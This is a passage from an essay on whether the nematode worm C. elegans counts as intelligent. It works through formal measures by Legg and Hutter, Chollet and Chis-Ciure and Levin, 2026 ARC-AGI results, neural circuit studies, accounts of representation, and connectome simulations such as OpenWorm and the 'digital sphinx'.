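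The reflex scores highest overall, although it is almost useless in two of the three environments. The simplest environment (2 bits) has 64 times the weight of the most complex one (8 bits), so a lead of 0.2 in the simplest adds 0.05 to the total, while a lead of 0.7 in the most complex adds less than 0.003.

This example makes the formula look slightly worse than it is because it has only one environment of each length, although there are many more long programs than short ones. With five 8-bit environments instead of one, the learner would win, 0.232 to 0.231. In the full sum, general learners should usually beat specialists. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score because it can only play chess.

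They also describe a basic learning program that would score higher than Deep Blue. It keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action that has brought the most reward in the same situation, and otherwise it acts at random. This program might well score higher than the worm too. In a smell gradient, it would soon learn to keep going when the smell gets stronger and to turn when it gets weaker, which the worm does without learning. If an environment gave food for turning left whenever a certain smell appeared, the program would learn to turn left. Nobody has clearly shown that a worm can learn an arbitrary response like that. Anyone who thinks the worm is more intelligent than a small table of statistics has to explain what the formula leaves out.

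Legg and Hutter's measure deliberately ignores how few resources an agent uses. They argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. So the worm doesn't score higher for having only 302 neurons. It also doesn't score lower for having inherited its skills, because the formula only counts the reward an agent collects.

### The choice of language, and a missing threshold

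An environment's complexity depends on the language its program is written in, or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine that runs the program. A language with a built-in command for smell gradients can describe a gradient in fewer bits than a language without one. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. The added bits hardly matter when programs are a million bits long, but even one can matter a lot when programs are short. If the simplest environment in the table took 3 bits instead of 2, the reflex would score 0.119 and the learner 0.134, and the ranking would reverse.

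Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of machine can change which of two agents scores higher, and that nobody had found an elegant solution. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, which do well in many environments. The worm does well in few environments, and if most of its score comes from those, the choice of machine could decide where it ranks.

The worm's real surroundings would hardly count in most programming languages. Suppose the shortest program that simulates a rotting apple, with its bacteria, moulds and slugs, is 1,000 bits long, which is surely an underestimate. Its weight would be 2<sup>−1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>−301</sup>. Nearly all of the worm's score would come from toy worlds in which no worm has ever lived. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many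 environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. This objection is strong for the worm, because evolution has fitted it to common problems, which need not have the shortest descriptions. Legg and Hutter could reply that toy worlds also contain gradients, so a skill that works in an apple will earn some reward in them.

Even an exact score would not settle whether the worm is intelligent, because the formula for Υ doesn't set a score at which intelligence begins. Υ ranges continuously from 0 to at most 1. An agent that acts at random scores above 0, because some environments give a reward whatever it does, and AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run, has the highest score. The lack of a cut-off suits the liberal view, but someone with a conservative view would have to choose one on other grounds.

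Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can find the shortest description of everything. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments instead. Legg and Veness took up this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and warned that building a practical test is not straightforward. Testing a worm would be harder still, because an experimenter would have to turn each environment's symbols into something the worm can sense. Its score would depend partly on this translation, since the worm might do well if 0 and 1 were two smells but fail if they were two musical notes.

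### Skill-acquisition efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that adding up performance measures the wrong thing. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that developers can "buy" high performance on a known task, either by building in the answers or by supplying unlimited practice. He compares a program that an engineer wrote for one task to the ink and paper used to write down a proof. It took intelligence to produce, but it has none itself. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already has, and what it experiences, into new skills:

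*I* = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ<sub>C</sub> *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)]

- The tasks come from a chosen range, which Chollet calls the scope.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value placed on solving it.
- *C* is a course of training that brings the system up to that level, and *p*(*C*) is the probability that the system goes through that course.
- *P*, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contains before any training.
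- *E*, for experience, is the amount of new and relevant information that the training provides, as a share of the solution.
- *GD*, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution still missing after combining the untrained system with the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

Chollet measures these shares in bits. The formula for priors is

*P* = (*H*(solution) − *H*(solution | untrained system)) / *H*(solution)

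where *H*(solution) is the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and *H*(solution | untrained system) is how much of that program someone would still have to write if they already had a copy of the system.

Suppose the shortest program for climbing a smell gradient is 100 bits long. A newly hatched worm can already do this, so perhaps only 2 bits are missing, and *P* = (100 − 2)/100 = 0.98. The table compares this with two other tasks. For simplicity, ω and θ are both 1 and there is only one possible course of training, so each task contributes *GD*/(*P* + *E*).

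| Task (all numbers invented) | *P* | *E* | *GD* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing a smell gradient | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Avoiding a smell after meeting it with acid | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Solving an unfamiliar kind of problem | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Chemotaxis, perhaps the worm's most useful skill, adds almost nothing to its score. Learning adds more, but only if the worm has to generalise beyond its training. If the test exactly repeated the training, *GD* would be 0, and even a worm that learned perfectly would score nothing. Cohen and Rabinowitch trained worms on diacetyl and acid together and tested them on diacetyl without acid, so their worms had to generalise a little. The sort of achievement in the last row would add far more than the others, but there is the least evidence for it in the worm.

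### Should evolution's work count?

Chollet discounts inborn knowledge about the world but not inborn ways of learning, which he regards as intelligence itself. He admits that the boundary between the two is blurred, and it is blurred in the worm. The worm's readiness to connect a smell with starvation could be either a way of learning or inherited knowledge that smells are a good guide to food.

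There is a good case for discounting inborn skills. A foal can stand within hours of birth and a child takes about a year, but nobody thinks this makes the foal more intelligent. Inborn skills are also a poor guide to how an animal will cope with something its ancestors never met. But a measure meant to predict how a worm will do in an ordinary rotting apple should count all its abilities, inborn or learned.

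The comparison with an engineer's program also fits animals less well. Chollet credits the program's skill to the engineer, who is intelligent. The worm got its chemotaxis from natural selection, and Chollet himself notes that people don't call evolution intelligent, even though it fits many definitions of intelligence. A skill can exist without any intelligence behind it, so his view is consistent, but we can't discount the worm's inherited skill on the grounds that the credit belongs to an intelligent designer. A better reason to discount it is that it tells us little about what the worm could do if its environment changed.

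The worm's score also depends on the range of tasks. Chollet argues that AI researchers should use tasks that matter to people, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents. On those tasks the worm would score about zero. On tasks from a worm's life, such as telling harmful bacteria from harmless ones by smell, it would score above zero and most people would do badly. Chollet says that a fair comparison needs tasks that both systems can learn to the same standard. A worm and a person have almost no such tasks in common, so by his criterion there is no fair way to say how much less intelligent the worm is.

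*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's definition, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. This seems the right way to apply Chollet's idea to the worm. Quick learning in new situations would be good evidence that the worm is intelligent, but the formula need not determine what else counts as intelligence.

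### The ARC-AGI tests in 2026

Chollet's formula has the same practical problem as Legg and Hutter's, because it depends on the lengths of shortest programs. He therefore built a test in its spirit, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count, and developers do not see the final puzzles in advance.

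AI systems have improved quickly on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03%. In the results released on 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85%, and Yi-Chia Chen's system reached 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small interactive games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures intelligence by the number of actions a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game, compared with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a different set-up, EconoTimes reported in October 2026. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also scored much higher after a change of set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*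 (2026) attributes the improvement to letting the model retain its earlier reasoning and compact its record of a long game.

In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes how one of the leading competition entries learns a new game. Its agents test guesses about the rules with short batches of actions. They write down which rules they have confirmed or ruled out, and use these notes later. Nobody trains the underlying model on the test games. On the public leaderboards, the system scored 75.56 for ARC-AGI-3 and 87.22 for ARC-AGI-2.

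AI systems can therefore now solve problems that neither they nor their developers have seen before, which is the ability Chollet wanted to measure. However, their scores are not the values his formula would give, because they leave out its denominator. Two systems with the same score may have started with very different amounts of knowledge and used very different amounts of computing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems of similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

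Taking prior knowledge into account could, in principle, help the worm. Frieder's system starts from a language model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The worm's genome has about 100 million letters, which would fit into 25 megabytes. Chollet counts only the knowledge that bears on a task, so these totals are not values of *P*. But an animal that learns a little could have a higher ratio of learning to prior knowledge than a program that learns a great deal but starts with far more knowledge. If it did, most people would conclude that the ratio doesn't measure what they mean by intelligence.

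*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different objection, that this sort of test may measure skill at one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The worm can't see the grids, so a score of zero would not be evidence about its intelligence. A test more like ARC-AGI-3 might work better. Experimenters could put worms in a series of small arenas, each with its own hidden rule about where the food is, and count the turns each worm makes before finding it. The rules would have to prevent worms from finding the food just by following a smell.

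### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin give full credit for inborn skill. They treat any problem as a search for a state that meets some goal, and ask how much better the agent searches than chance:

*K* = log<sub>10</sub>(τ<sub>blind</sub> / τ<sub>agent</sub>)

Here τ<sub>agent</sub> is the average amount of time, energy or another resource that the agent's search uses, and τ<sub>blind</sub> is the average for a searcher that picks its moves at random. The logarithm is base 10, so if a random walker takes 2,000 seconds to reach a patch of food and the worm takes 200, the ratio is 10 and *K* = 1. An agent that does no better than chance has a *K* of 0, and one that does a hundred times better has a *K* of 2.

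To use the formula, a researcher must first describe the problem by listing the possible states, the available moves and the resources each one uses, the physically impossible moves, what makes one state better than another, and how far ahead the agent can look. The random searcher must face the same problem. Chis-Ciure and Levin see having to describe the problem as an advantage, because it forces people who argue about intelligence in simple organisms to state their assumptions.

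They worked through two examples. In one, the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* crawls towards a source of cyclic AMP, a chemical signal. They assumed a journey of 100 micrometres, about ten times the length of the cell. Without a signal, these cells wander at random and spread out at a rate, *D*, of 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. The time for the random search is then roughly

τ<sub>blind</sub> = distance² / *D* = 100² / 40 to 100² / 30 = 250 to 333 minutes

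or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. Chis-Ciure and Levin took 100 seconds as the time for the guided journey, which makes the amoeba 150 to 200 times better than chance and gives a *K* of 2.18 to 2.30.

The figure of 100 seconds looks too low. In the same paper, the amoeba pushes out a bulge about 3 micrometres long roughly every 15 seconds. If each bulge moved the cell forward by its full length, 100 micrometres would take about 500 seconds. The amoeba would then be only 30 to 40 times better than chance, and *K* would be about 1.5.

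Their other example is a flatworm, *Dugesia japonica*, which can regrow its head. When researchers kept these flatworms in barium chloride, most of them lost their heads within three days. By day 37 they had grown new heads that could tolerate the chemical. About 2,700 genes were more or less active than usual in the new heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin calculated *K* as follows:

1. They assumed that tolerance requires the right change in just ten of those 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> ways to choose ten.
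2. They assumed that 100,000 stem cells each try one new combination every 30 hours. Trying them all would take about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> seconds.
3. The flatworms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds.
4. The ratio is about 10<sup>21</sup>, so *K* is about 21.

Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a minimum, because the real number of possible changes is much larger. But the result depends heavily on the figure of ten genes, which is a guess. If the right change in five genes were enough, there would be only about 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> combinations, and *K* would fall below 9. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million combinations worked, *K* would fall by about 6. These changes would lower the flatworm's score by far more than the amoeba's entire score.

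### What counts as random?

The same problem arises with the worm. Even if a worm always takes 200 seconds to reach a patch of food at a fixed distance, its *K* depends on the random searcher.

| Random searcher (invented times) | τ<sub>blind</sub> | *K* of the same worm |
|---|---|---|
| Crawls in runs of the worm's usual length | 2,000 s | 1.0 |
| Does the same on a plate with ten times the area | 20,000 s | 2.0 |
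| Crawls on the original plate in runs one-twentieth as long | 40,000 s | 2.3 |

A larger plate gives the random searcher more area to wander in, but the worm still follows the smell. Shorter runs slow the random searcher down because it keeps going back over the same ground. Researchers would also have to decide whether to count long runs as part of the worm's skill or just as a feature of its body. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that *K* is only as good as the random baseline. Researchers could reduce the guesswork by using real worms that cannot smell the food as the baseline. Comparing search times would then measure what smell adds to the worm's other abilities, but not how intelligent it is overall.

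A fixed program can also have a very high *K*. Opening a lock with ten dials, each with ten digits, by trying combinations at random would take ten billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a simple machine that turns each dial until it clicks will open the lock in at most 100 steps, so its *K* is at least 8. This is far higher than the amoeba's, but the machine learns nothing and can do nothing else. With twenty dials, the same rule would have a *K* of almost 18.

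The lock also shows why a *K* of 21 may be less impressive than it sounds. *K* is large mostly because a blind search would be so inefficient, and a little feedback can remove nearly all of the difficulty. If a flatworm cell does slightly better with one of the ten genes adjusted, and better still with two, it can improve step by step without having to search through 10<sup>27</sup> combinations. *K* would be the same whether the flatworm used this kind of feedback or a much cleverer method.

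Chis-Ciure and Levin define intelligence as effective search despite unforeseen obstacles, and they quote William James's idea of reaching a fixed goal by variable means. Their formula doesn't include obstacles, but researchers could add them to the experiment. They could measure a worm's *K* on an open plate, put a barrier between it and the food, and measure *K* again against a random searcher facing the same barrier. A worm that only follows the gradient might get stuck against the barrier, and its *K* would fall sharply. The lock machine would fail a similar test as soon as one of the dials stopped clicking. A *K* that stayed high across many such tests would be much better evidence of flexibility than one high score.

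### Tests designed for people

Another approach is to measure a system against human abilities. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed defining artificial general intelligence as matching the mental versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities, including reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and memory, from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and weighted them equally.

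The worm has no score on this definition. It has memory, one of the abilities on the list, but it cannot take the memory tests, which use things like words and pictures. A score of zero would wrongly suggest that it had tried to remember and failed.

This is a fault only when someone treats a definition meant for comparing AI systems with people as a definition of intelligence in general. Legg and Hutter object to using human tests as a standard for machines partly because the tests are so human-centred. They add that such tests assume the test-taker isn't just a collection of special tricks for answering test questions, which is safe to assume about a person but not about a computer.

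Psychologists' methods may be more useful for studying the worm than their questions are. Early in the 20th century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, *g*. Researchers could test several hundred worms on learning, escape and food choice, and see whether the same worms do well on all three.

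A general factor in worms would be hard to interpret. Chollet points out that scores in running, swimming and sit-ups would also correlate, because some people are fitter than others, but this doesn't mean that the human body can cope with any physical task. Similarly, a general factor in worms might only mean that healthy worms do better at everything. Even if it did reflect mental ability, it would rank worms against one another but not show how the worm compares with a honeybee.

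### How much the worm computes

Li, Leifer and Wolpert (2025), in *Measuring amount of computation done by C.elegans using whole brain neural activity*, used a measure that doesn't depend on tasks. They recorded the activity of most of the neurons in the worm's head and tested how hard that activity was to reproduce with a statistical model. The model describes many neurons with a few hidden quantities that change over time. If a model with, say, four hidden quantities reproduces one recording well and another badly, the second recording contains more computation by their measure.

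Before applying this to the worm, they tested four kinds of model on systems whose ranking researchers already agree on. These included cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to their neighbours. They chose the only kind of model that put all four classes of automata in the right order. They then divided the recordings of moving worms into 15-second segments. Computation was highest during reversals and turns, lower during forward crawling, and lowest in immobilised worms. Worms with a fluorescent marker that does not respond to neural activity gave much lower values, so movement of the neurons under the microscope does not explain the result.

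Li and colleagues' measure is useful for comparing states of the same nervous system. For example, researchers could use it to see whether a worm's neural activity becomes more complex while it learns. Li and colleagues do not claim to have measured intelligence. Their measure has no absolute units, and its results depend on the choice of model, so it cannot show how much the worm computes or set a minimum for intelligence.

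The amount of computation a system does can also be entirely unrelated to its intelligence. Li and colleagues checked their method on several systems, including the Lorenz equations, a simple mathematical model that can behave chaotically. The model ranked highest on their measure when it was chaotic, although it has no goals and solves no problems. A worm that thrashed about unpredictably might outrank one that crawled smoothly to its food. If a worm found a simpler way to reach the same food just as quickly, its computation would go down while its performance stayed the same.

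## Whether the inner workings matter: circuits, representations and simulated worms

Two worms could reach the same food equally fast, with equally busy neurons, and still work differently inside. One might keep a record of where it had fed, while the other only turned more often when a smell faded. Anyone who judges intelligence by behaviour alone has to call them equally intelligent for as long as they behave alike. Block designed his lookup table to show that judging this way is a mistake in principle. The question is also practical for the worm, because biologists can examine its inner workings and even try to copy them.

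### A trade-off traced from cell to cell

A worm feeding on bacteria backs away quickly from dilute octanol, then moves forward and resumes eating. A hungry worm takes longer to react, but then makes a long reversal and leaves in a new direction. Many writers on animal minds treat a trade-off like this, between a bad smell and the chance of food, as a sign that the animal feels something. In *What if worms were sentient?*, Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023) accepted this for the sake of argument and asked which neurons would produce the feeling.

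They pieced together a circuit from experiments in which researchers had removed, silenced or switched on particular neurons:

1. ASH detects octanol. Worms without it ignore dilute octanol whether or not they are hungry. When researchers switch ASH on with light, hungry and feeding worms back away alike, so ASH alone cannot explain the effect of hunger.
2. AWC makes reversals longer when it is active, and the smell of food quietens it.
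3. AIB receives signals from both ASH and AWC and combines them.
4. RIM loosens the link between AIB and AVA. When researchers silence RIM, the response becomes more predictable and more like a reflex.
5. AVA commands backward crawling, and worms without it cannot reverse.

Hunger acts on this circuit partly through serotonin. Bacteria stimulate two neurons in the worm's throat, called NSM, to release serotonin, which makes ASH more responsive. Worms that have no food but are given serotonin react to octanol as though they were feeding. Worms that are feeding react as though they had no food if their NSM neurons have lost their serotonin.

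Zalucki and colleagues then compared the circuit with parts of the mammalian nervous system. Its layers of interneurons between sensing and movement resemble those in the spinal cord, the retina and the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. None of these seems to produce experience in people. For example, when doctors stimulated a paralysed patient's brain directly, he felt his body in a particular position, although the spinal cord was not involved. They conclude that the worm's circuit is unlikely to produce experience either, and that trade-offs are not good evidence of it. They also ask whether experience is "explained or explained away" once researchers find a circuit that is enough for the behaviour.

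They call these five types of neuron necessary and sufficient for the trade-off, which is too strong. The effect of hunger also depends on the NSM neurons, which are not among the five. Worms without RIM can still make long reversals, and Zalucki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested how manipulating RIM or AVA affects the response to octanol. Hungry worms without AIB reacted quickly, like feeding worms, but feeding worms with a less active AIB reacted slowly, like hungry ones. Both changes reduce AIB's activity, so its role must be more complex than the circuit diagram shows.

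### Does a complete circuit leave room for intelligence?

If biologists filled all these gaps, someone might argue that the neurons fully explain why a hungry worm tolerates octanol, so intelligence has nothing left to explain and the worm has none. This argument extends Zalucki and colleagues' reasoning about experience to intelligence, a step they do not take themselves.

A complete account of what causes an animal's behavior could leave out intelligence without showing that the animal lacks it. People who think that pain makes an animal withdraw are proposing a cause, so a complete list of causes that left out pain would be a problem for them. But on most definitions, intelligence is a description of how well, and over how wide a range, the neurons guide the animal, rather than an additional cause. Similarly, a sprinter can be fast even though a full account of how her nerves and muscles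 won the race would not list speed as a separate cause.

Knowing the mechanism behind a worm's behavior is no more a reason to deny that the worm is intelligent than it would be for a person, whose brain also consists of circuits. Zalucki and colleagues themselves describe a group of neurons in the mouse's hypothalamus that, when activated by a hormone from the empty stomach, drives the mouse to look for food and eat it.

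The comparison with the spinal cord is also a weak argument against the worm's intelligence. The resemblance is very general, and the primary visual cortex shares it despite belonging to a system that everyone calls intelligent. The question is whether the whole animal is intelligent, and five types of neuron are only a small part of the worm.

Knowing the circuit can still help researchers find situations where the worm responds wrongly. After a dose of serotonin, a worm without food reacts like a feeding worm. It is relying on a chemical signal and apparently has no other way to check whether food is there. Drugs can also mislead people about their hunger, but people can see that their plate is empty. The more of the worm's choices depend on one or two such signals, the less flexible those choices probably are.

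### Representations that can be wrong

Fred Adams, the philosopher who would exclude bacteria from cognition, objects to their kind of inner workings, not to the fact that they have a mechanism. He and his co-authors reserve "cognitive" for processes that use representations, and they set several conditions:

- The internal state has a meaning, so it can be accurate or inaccurate.
- Its meaning does not depend on anyone else's mind. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, calls this "non-derived content". A mark on a thermometer means 20°C only because people decided that it should.
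- It can be false, or be about something that isn't there.
- It affects behaviour because of what it means.

The requirement that a state can be wrong excludes many states. Smoke is a sign of fire, but when there is smoke without fire, only someone who believed there was a fire has made a mistake. Like the smoke, a state that merely responds to whatever is causing it cannot be wrong.

Adams thinks that plants and bacteria respond to their immediate surroundings in a fixed way. According to Ortin's *The Philosophy Of Plant Cognition*, Adams compared plants to garage doors, which move when something triggers them. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply in *Are plants cognitive?* that plants behave like animals in many ways, although the evidence that plants learn by association is weak. The worm is a clearer exception to Adams's description, because its response to a smell can depend on what happened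 hours ago. That alone doesn't give it representations, because the behaviour of a garage door built to ignore every third press of its button would also depend on the past.

A worm that has starved in the presence of butanone learns to avoid the smell. If an experimenter then puts food beside butanone, the worm will miss the food. The worm's internal state could mean "there is no food near butanone", which would now be false, or it could equally be an instruction to keep away from butanone. An instruction can't be false, even when following it leads to a bad result. The worm would behave the same way in both cases, so its learned avoidance doesn't show that it meets Adams's conditions.

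The worm's memory for salt is a better candidate for a representation. Worms raised at 50 mM salt move toward that concentration whether they start in higher or lower salt, so something in them must correspond to 50 mM in particular, and not just to salt being good. If the food has since moved to 80 mM, the stored value will lead them to the wrong place, which looks more like an error about the world. Unlike a thermostat's setting, the stored value doesn't get its meaning from a user.

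However, a sensory neuron that had adjusted to 50 mM and responded to any departure from it could produce the same behaviour. Whether such an adjustment counts as a representation depends on how strictly we define the term. The case for calling it one would be stronger if the worm could use the stored concentration for more than one purpose, seeking it in some circumstances and avoiding it in others.

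### Where beliefs and desires begin

This flexible use of information is central to Carruthers's account of minds in *On Being Simple Minded* (2004). He argues that ants and bees have minds. On his account, a mind needs beliefs, which guide behaviour, and desires, which motivate it, but it doesn't need language or consciousness. The beliefs and desires must be separate internal states with parts, and how they combine must depend on those parts. An animal doesn't qualify just because an observer finds it convenient to describe it in these terms.

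Carruthers explains why several simpler arrangements fall short:

- **Inborn routines.** An Australian digger wasp builds a tower over her burrow and finishes it with a bell that keeps out parasites. If someone drills a hole in the tower, she doesn't repair it, but builds another tower and bell on top of the hole. She seems to have no idea what the tower is for.
- **Conditioned habits.** An animal that has learned a fixed response to a signal needs no belief about what the signal means.
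- **Inborn strategies with conditions attached.** A male cricket may wait silently near a singing male to intercept females, then start singing if the other male disappears. Something in the cricket selects between strategies, but it doesn't have to do so by combining beliefs with desires.

Bees do more than this. A bee that has learned there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive uses that information to fly north from the hive when it wants nectar, and south from the flowers when it wants to go home. Carruthers finds it wildly implausible that bees instead have a separate mechanism for each activity, because there would have to be at least five, each working out the same distances and directions.

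He credits bees with a few dozen types of desire and a few thousand types of belief. A bee with 30 desires and 3,000 beliefs, for example, could combine them into up to 90,000 pairs, so it can act suitably on a combination it has never met. An animal that relied on habits would have to learn each of these responses separately.

The worm does poorly on this test. Most of its known learning is conditioning, which Carruthers doesn't count. When it accepts sparse food after exploring, it could be following an inborn conditional strategy, like the cricket. Male worms that had learned to associate one smell with both starvation and mates kept two separate memories, which looks more like two associations than one belief serving two desires. Zalucki and colleagues credit the worm with "sensory maps" based on the T-maze experiments, but a learned bias towards one side would explain those results without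 a map.

Still, nobody seems to have tried the test with sickening food on the worm's memory for salt. Researchers could feed worms at 50 mM salt, make the same food sickening on a plate without salt, and see whether they still sought 50 mM. If they avoided it, they would have combined their memory of the concentration with their new aversion to the food.

Carruthers notes that in the experiments on rats, those that had become ill after eating a food stopped pressing a lever for it only if they had tasted it again since falling ill. They apparently had to discover that they now disliked it. The worms would also need to taste the food again, or their failure would prove little.

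Carruthers asks what it takes to have a mind, and an animal could presumably be intelligent without meeting all his conditions. Coelho Mollo thinks a useful notion of intelligence should not favour one kind of mechanism from the start, although he accepts that research might show that intelligence requires a particular organisation. He also thinks the popular explanation of intelligence as the processing of internal representations applies only to some forms of intelligence.

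There is good reason to agree, because if any internal state that tracks something counts as a representation, then thermostats have representations, and having them explains little. Rich representations like the bee's explain much more, but that doesn't show that all intelligent behaviour depends on them. They matter mainly because they let an animal deal with new combinations of circumstances. If a worm could do this another way, its lack of beliefs would be a poor reason to call it unintelligent.

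### What a wiring diagram leaves out

The worm's connectome shows which of its 302 neurons connect but not what their signals do, so it isn't enough to build a copy of the worm. For example, the neuron AWC releases the same neurotransmitter onto AIB and AIY, but it excites AIB and inhibits AIY because they have different receptors.

Zalucki and colleagues report that about 800 connections between neurons appear in every adult worm. If a modeller had to guess whether each one excites or inhibits, there would be

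2<sup>800</sup> ≈ 10<sup>241</sup>

possible networks, even before choosing how strong each connection should be. Biologists know enough about the worm's chemistry to rule out most of these. But Liu, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *From small brains to smart machines*, still describe the changing strengths of synapses, the effects of neuromodulators and the influence of the animal's internal state as poorly characterised. A modeller also has to simulate the body, because each movement changes what the worm senses next.

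In 2004, a group in Hiroshima used machine learning to find values for the missing connection strengths that made a virtual worm retreat from a prod. This showed that those strengths could produce the behaviour, but not that real worms have the same ones.

OpenWorm, an international project whose software is free to use, aims to simulate all 959 of the worm's cells. It began with crawling, which involves the 302 neurons and 95 muscle cells. In 2015 its coordinator, Stephen Larson, estimated that it was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to where it needed to be. Its volunteers have built a physics engine for the worm's body and models of its connectome and muscle, but as of 2026 a complete simulated worm is still a long-term goal.

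Later simulations are more detailed. Liu and colleagues describe one from 2024, by Zhao and colleagues, that combines the shapes and connections of neurons, the muscles, a soft body and the surroundings. Liu and colleagues think it could replace some slow experiments on living worms. It is a better research tool than its predecessors, but modelers working at this level of detail still have to fill in whatever biologists have not measured. A realistic crawl is weak evidence that they filled those gaps correctly.

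### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. It had joined a simulation of the fly's brain to a published model of the fly's visual system and a virtual body with 87 joints. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the company also used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to make the parts work together. Its head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceded that this was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

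Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded within two weeks with an intentionally absurd model, which they describe in *The digital sphinx* (2026). They used the worm's connectome to make a fly walk:

1. They simulated the worm's 302 neurons, with connections based on its connectome, and kept this part fixed.
2. They fed it sensory information from a virtual fly's body.
3. They added an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles.
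4. They trained the added network by reinforcement learning to imitate the walking of real flies.

The fly walked realistically, even though the worm has no legs and its connectome can't contain instructions for using them. Brunton's team regard the result as scientifically meaningless, and intend it as a warning to anyone who takes realistic movement as proof that the brain controlling it is lifelike.

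A simplified example shows how much the added network could do. Suppose the worm's neurons supply just two rhythmic signals, cos *t* and sin *t*, and that the trained network sets the position of each leg to

position = *a* × cos *t* + *b* × sin *t*

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the leg swings in time with the first signal. With *a* = −1 and *b* = 0, it swings in the opposite direction, and with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, it lags by a quarter of a cycle. Walking flies often move three legs together and then the other three, so twelve trained numbers, two per leg, would be enough to coordinate six such legs. The coordination would come entirely from training, with the worm's neurons supplying only the rhythm.

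Brunton's team think that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* pointed out that the team had not tested this, and suggested shuffling the connectome or replacing it with a random network or another simple system. Two reviewers also doubted that the result was entirely meaningless, since crawling and walking are both rhythmic and the trained network may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. If so, the worm's connectome would be much less useful for a task such as navigating by sight.

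One reviewer asked how the team could have discovered that the model was meaningless if they hadn't known from the start. They could not have found out by watching it walk. A better test is to damage the model and the animal in the same way. If removing AVA from a simulated worm stops it from reversing, and removing RIM makes its responses more predictable, as happens in real worms, then the simulation has captured something about how the worm works. This holds only if the simulation wasn't trained on the results of such tests.

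Nichele (2026), in *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, made the missing comparison on other tasks. In reservoir computing, signals pass through a fixed network, and training changes only a small module that reads the network's activity. Worm connectomes from different ages had no consistent advantage as the fixed network, and random networks of the same size often did better. The results depended heavily on the set-up and on how researchers had measured the connections. The comparison gives some support to Brunton's team, but it does not show that the wiring is bad for the worm, because the worm never has to do these tasks.

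Real wiring may help in other cases. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a network based on a fly's connectome to control a fly's body. It learned faster than the networks they compared it with, apparently because of its wiring, but the skill still came from training.

In September 2026 people posted videos of simulated fly brains playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the simulations whose code he could examine did not show a full loop from sensing to movement. The simulated fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber made little use of what it saw. It had been trained too heavily on one piece of music and could not cope with others, so testing it on a second song was enough to show that it lacked generality by Coelho Mollo's standards.

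### Small networks modelled on the worm

Engineers have borrowed from the worm to make small networks that do useful work, whether or not the networks behave like worms.

Hasani, Fuchs and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Associative Learning Representation in the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, modelled how the worm gets used to repeated taps, known as habituation, hoping to inspire new learning algorithms. They let the taps alter the flow of potassium through a simulated sensory neuron, and its response declined much as a real neuron's does. They also reproduced habituation by changing the synapses. Since they chose which quantities the taps would alter, the model shows that these changes could explain habituation, but not that the worm has a general method of learning that engineers can copy.

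The best-known network of this kind steers a car. Mathias Lechner and colleagues, including Hasani, published it in 2020. Its control section has 19 artificial neurons and 253 synapses, arranged in layers like the worm's sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons. Each neuron can also change how quickly it responds. If τ is its resting time constant, the time it takes to respond substantially, and *f* is the strength of its current input, then

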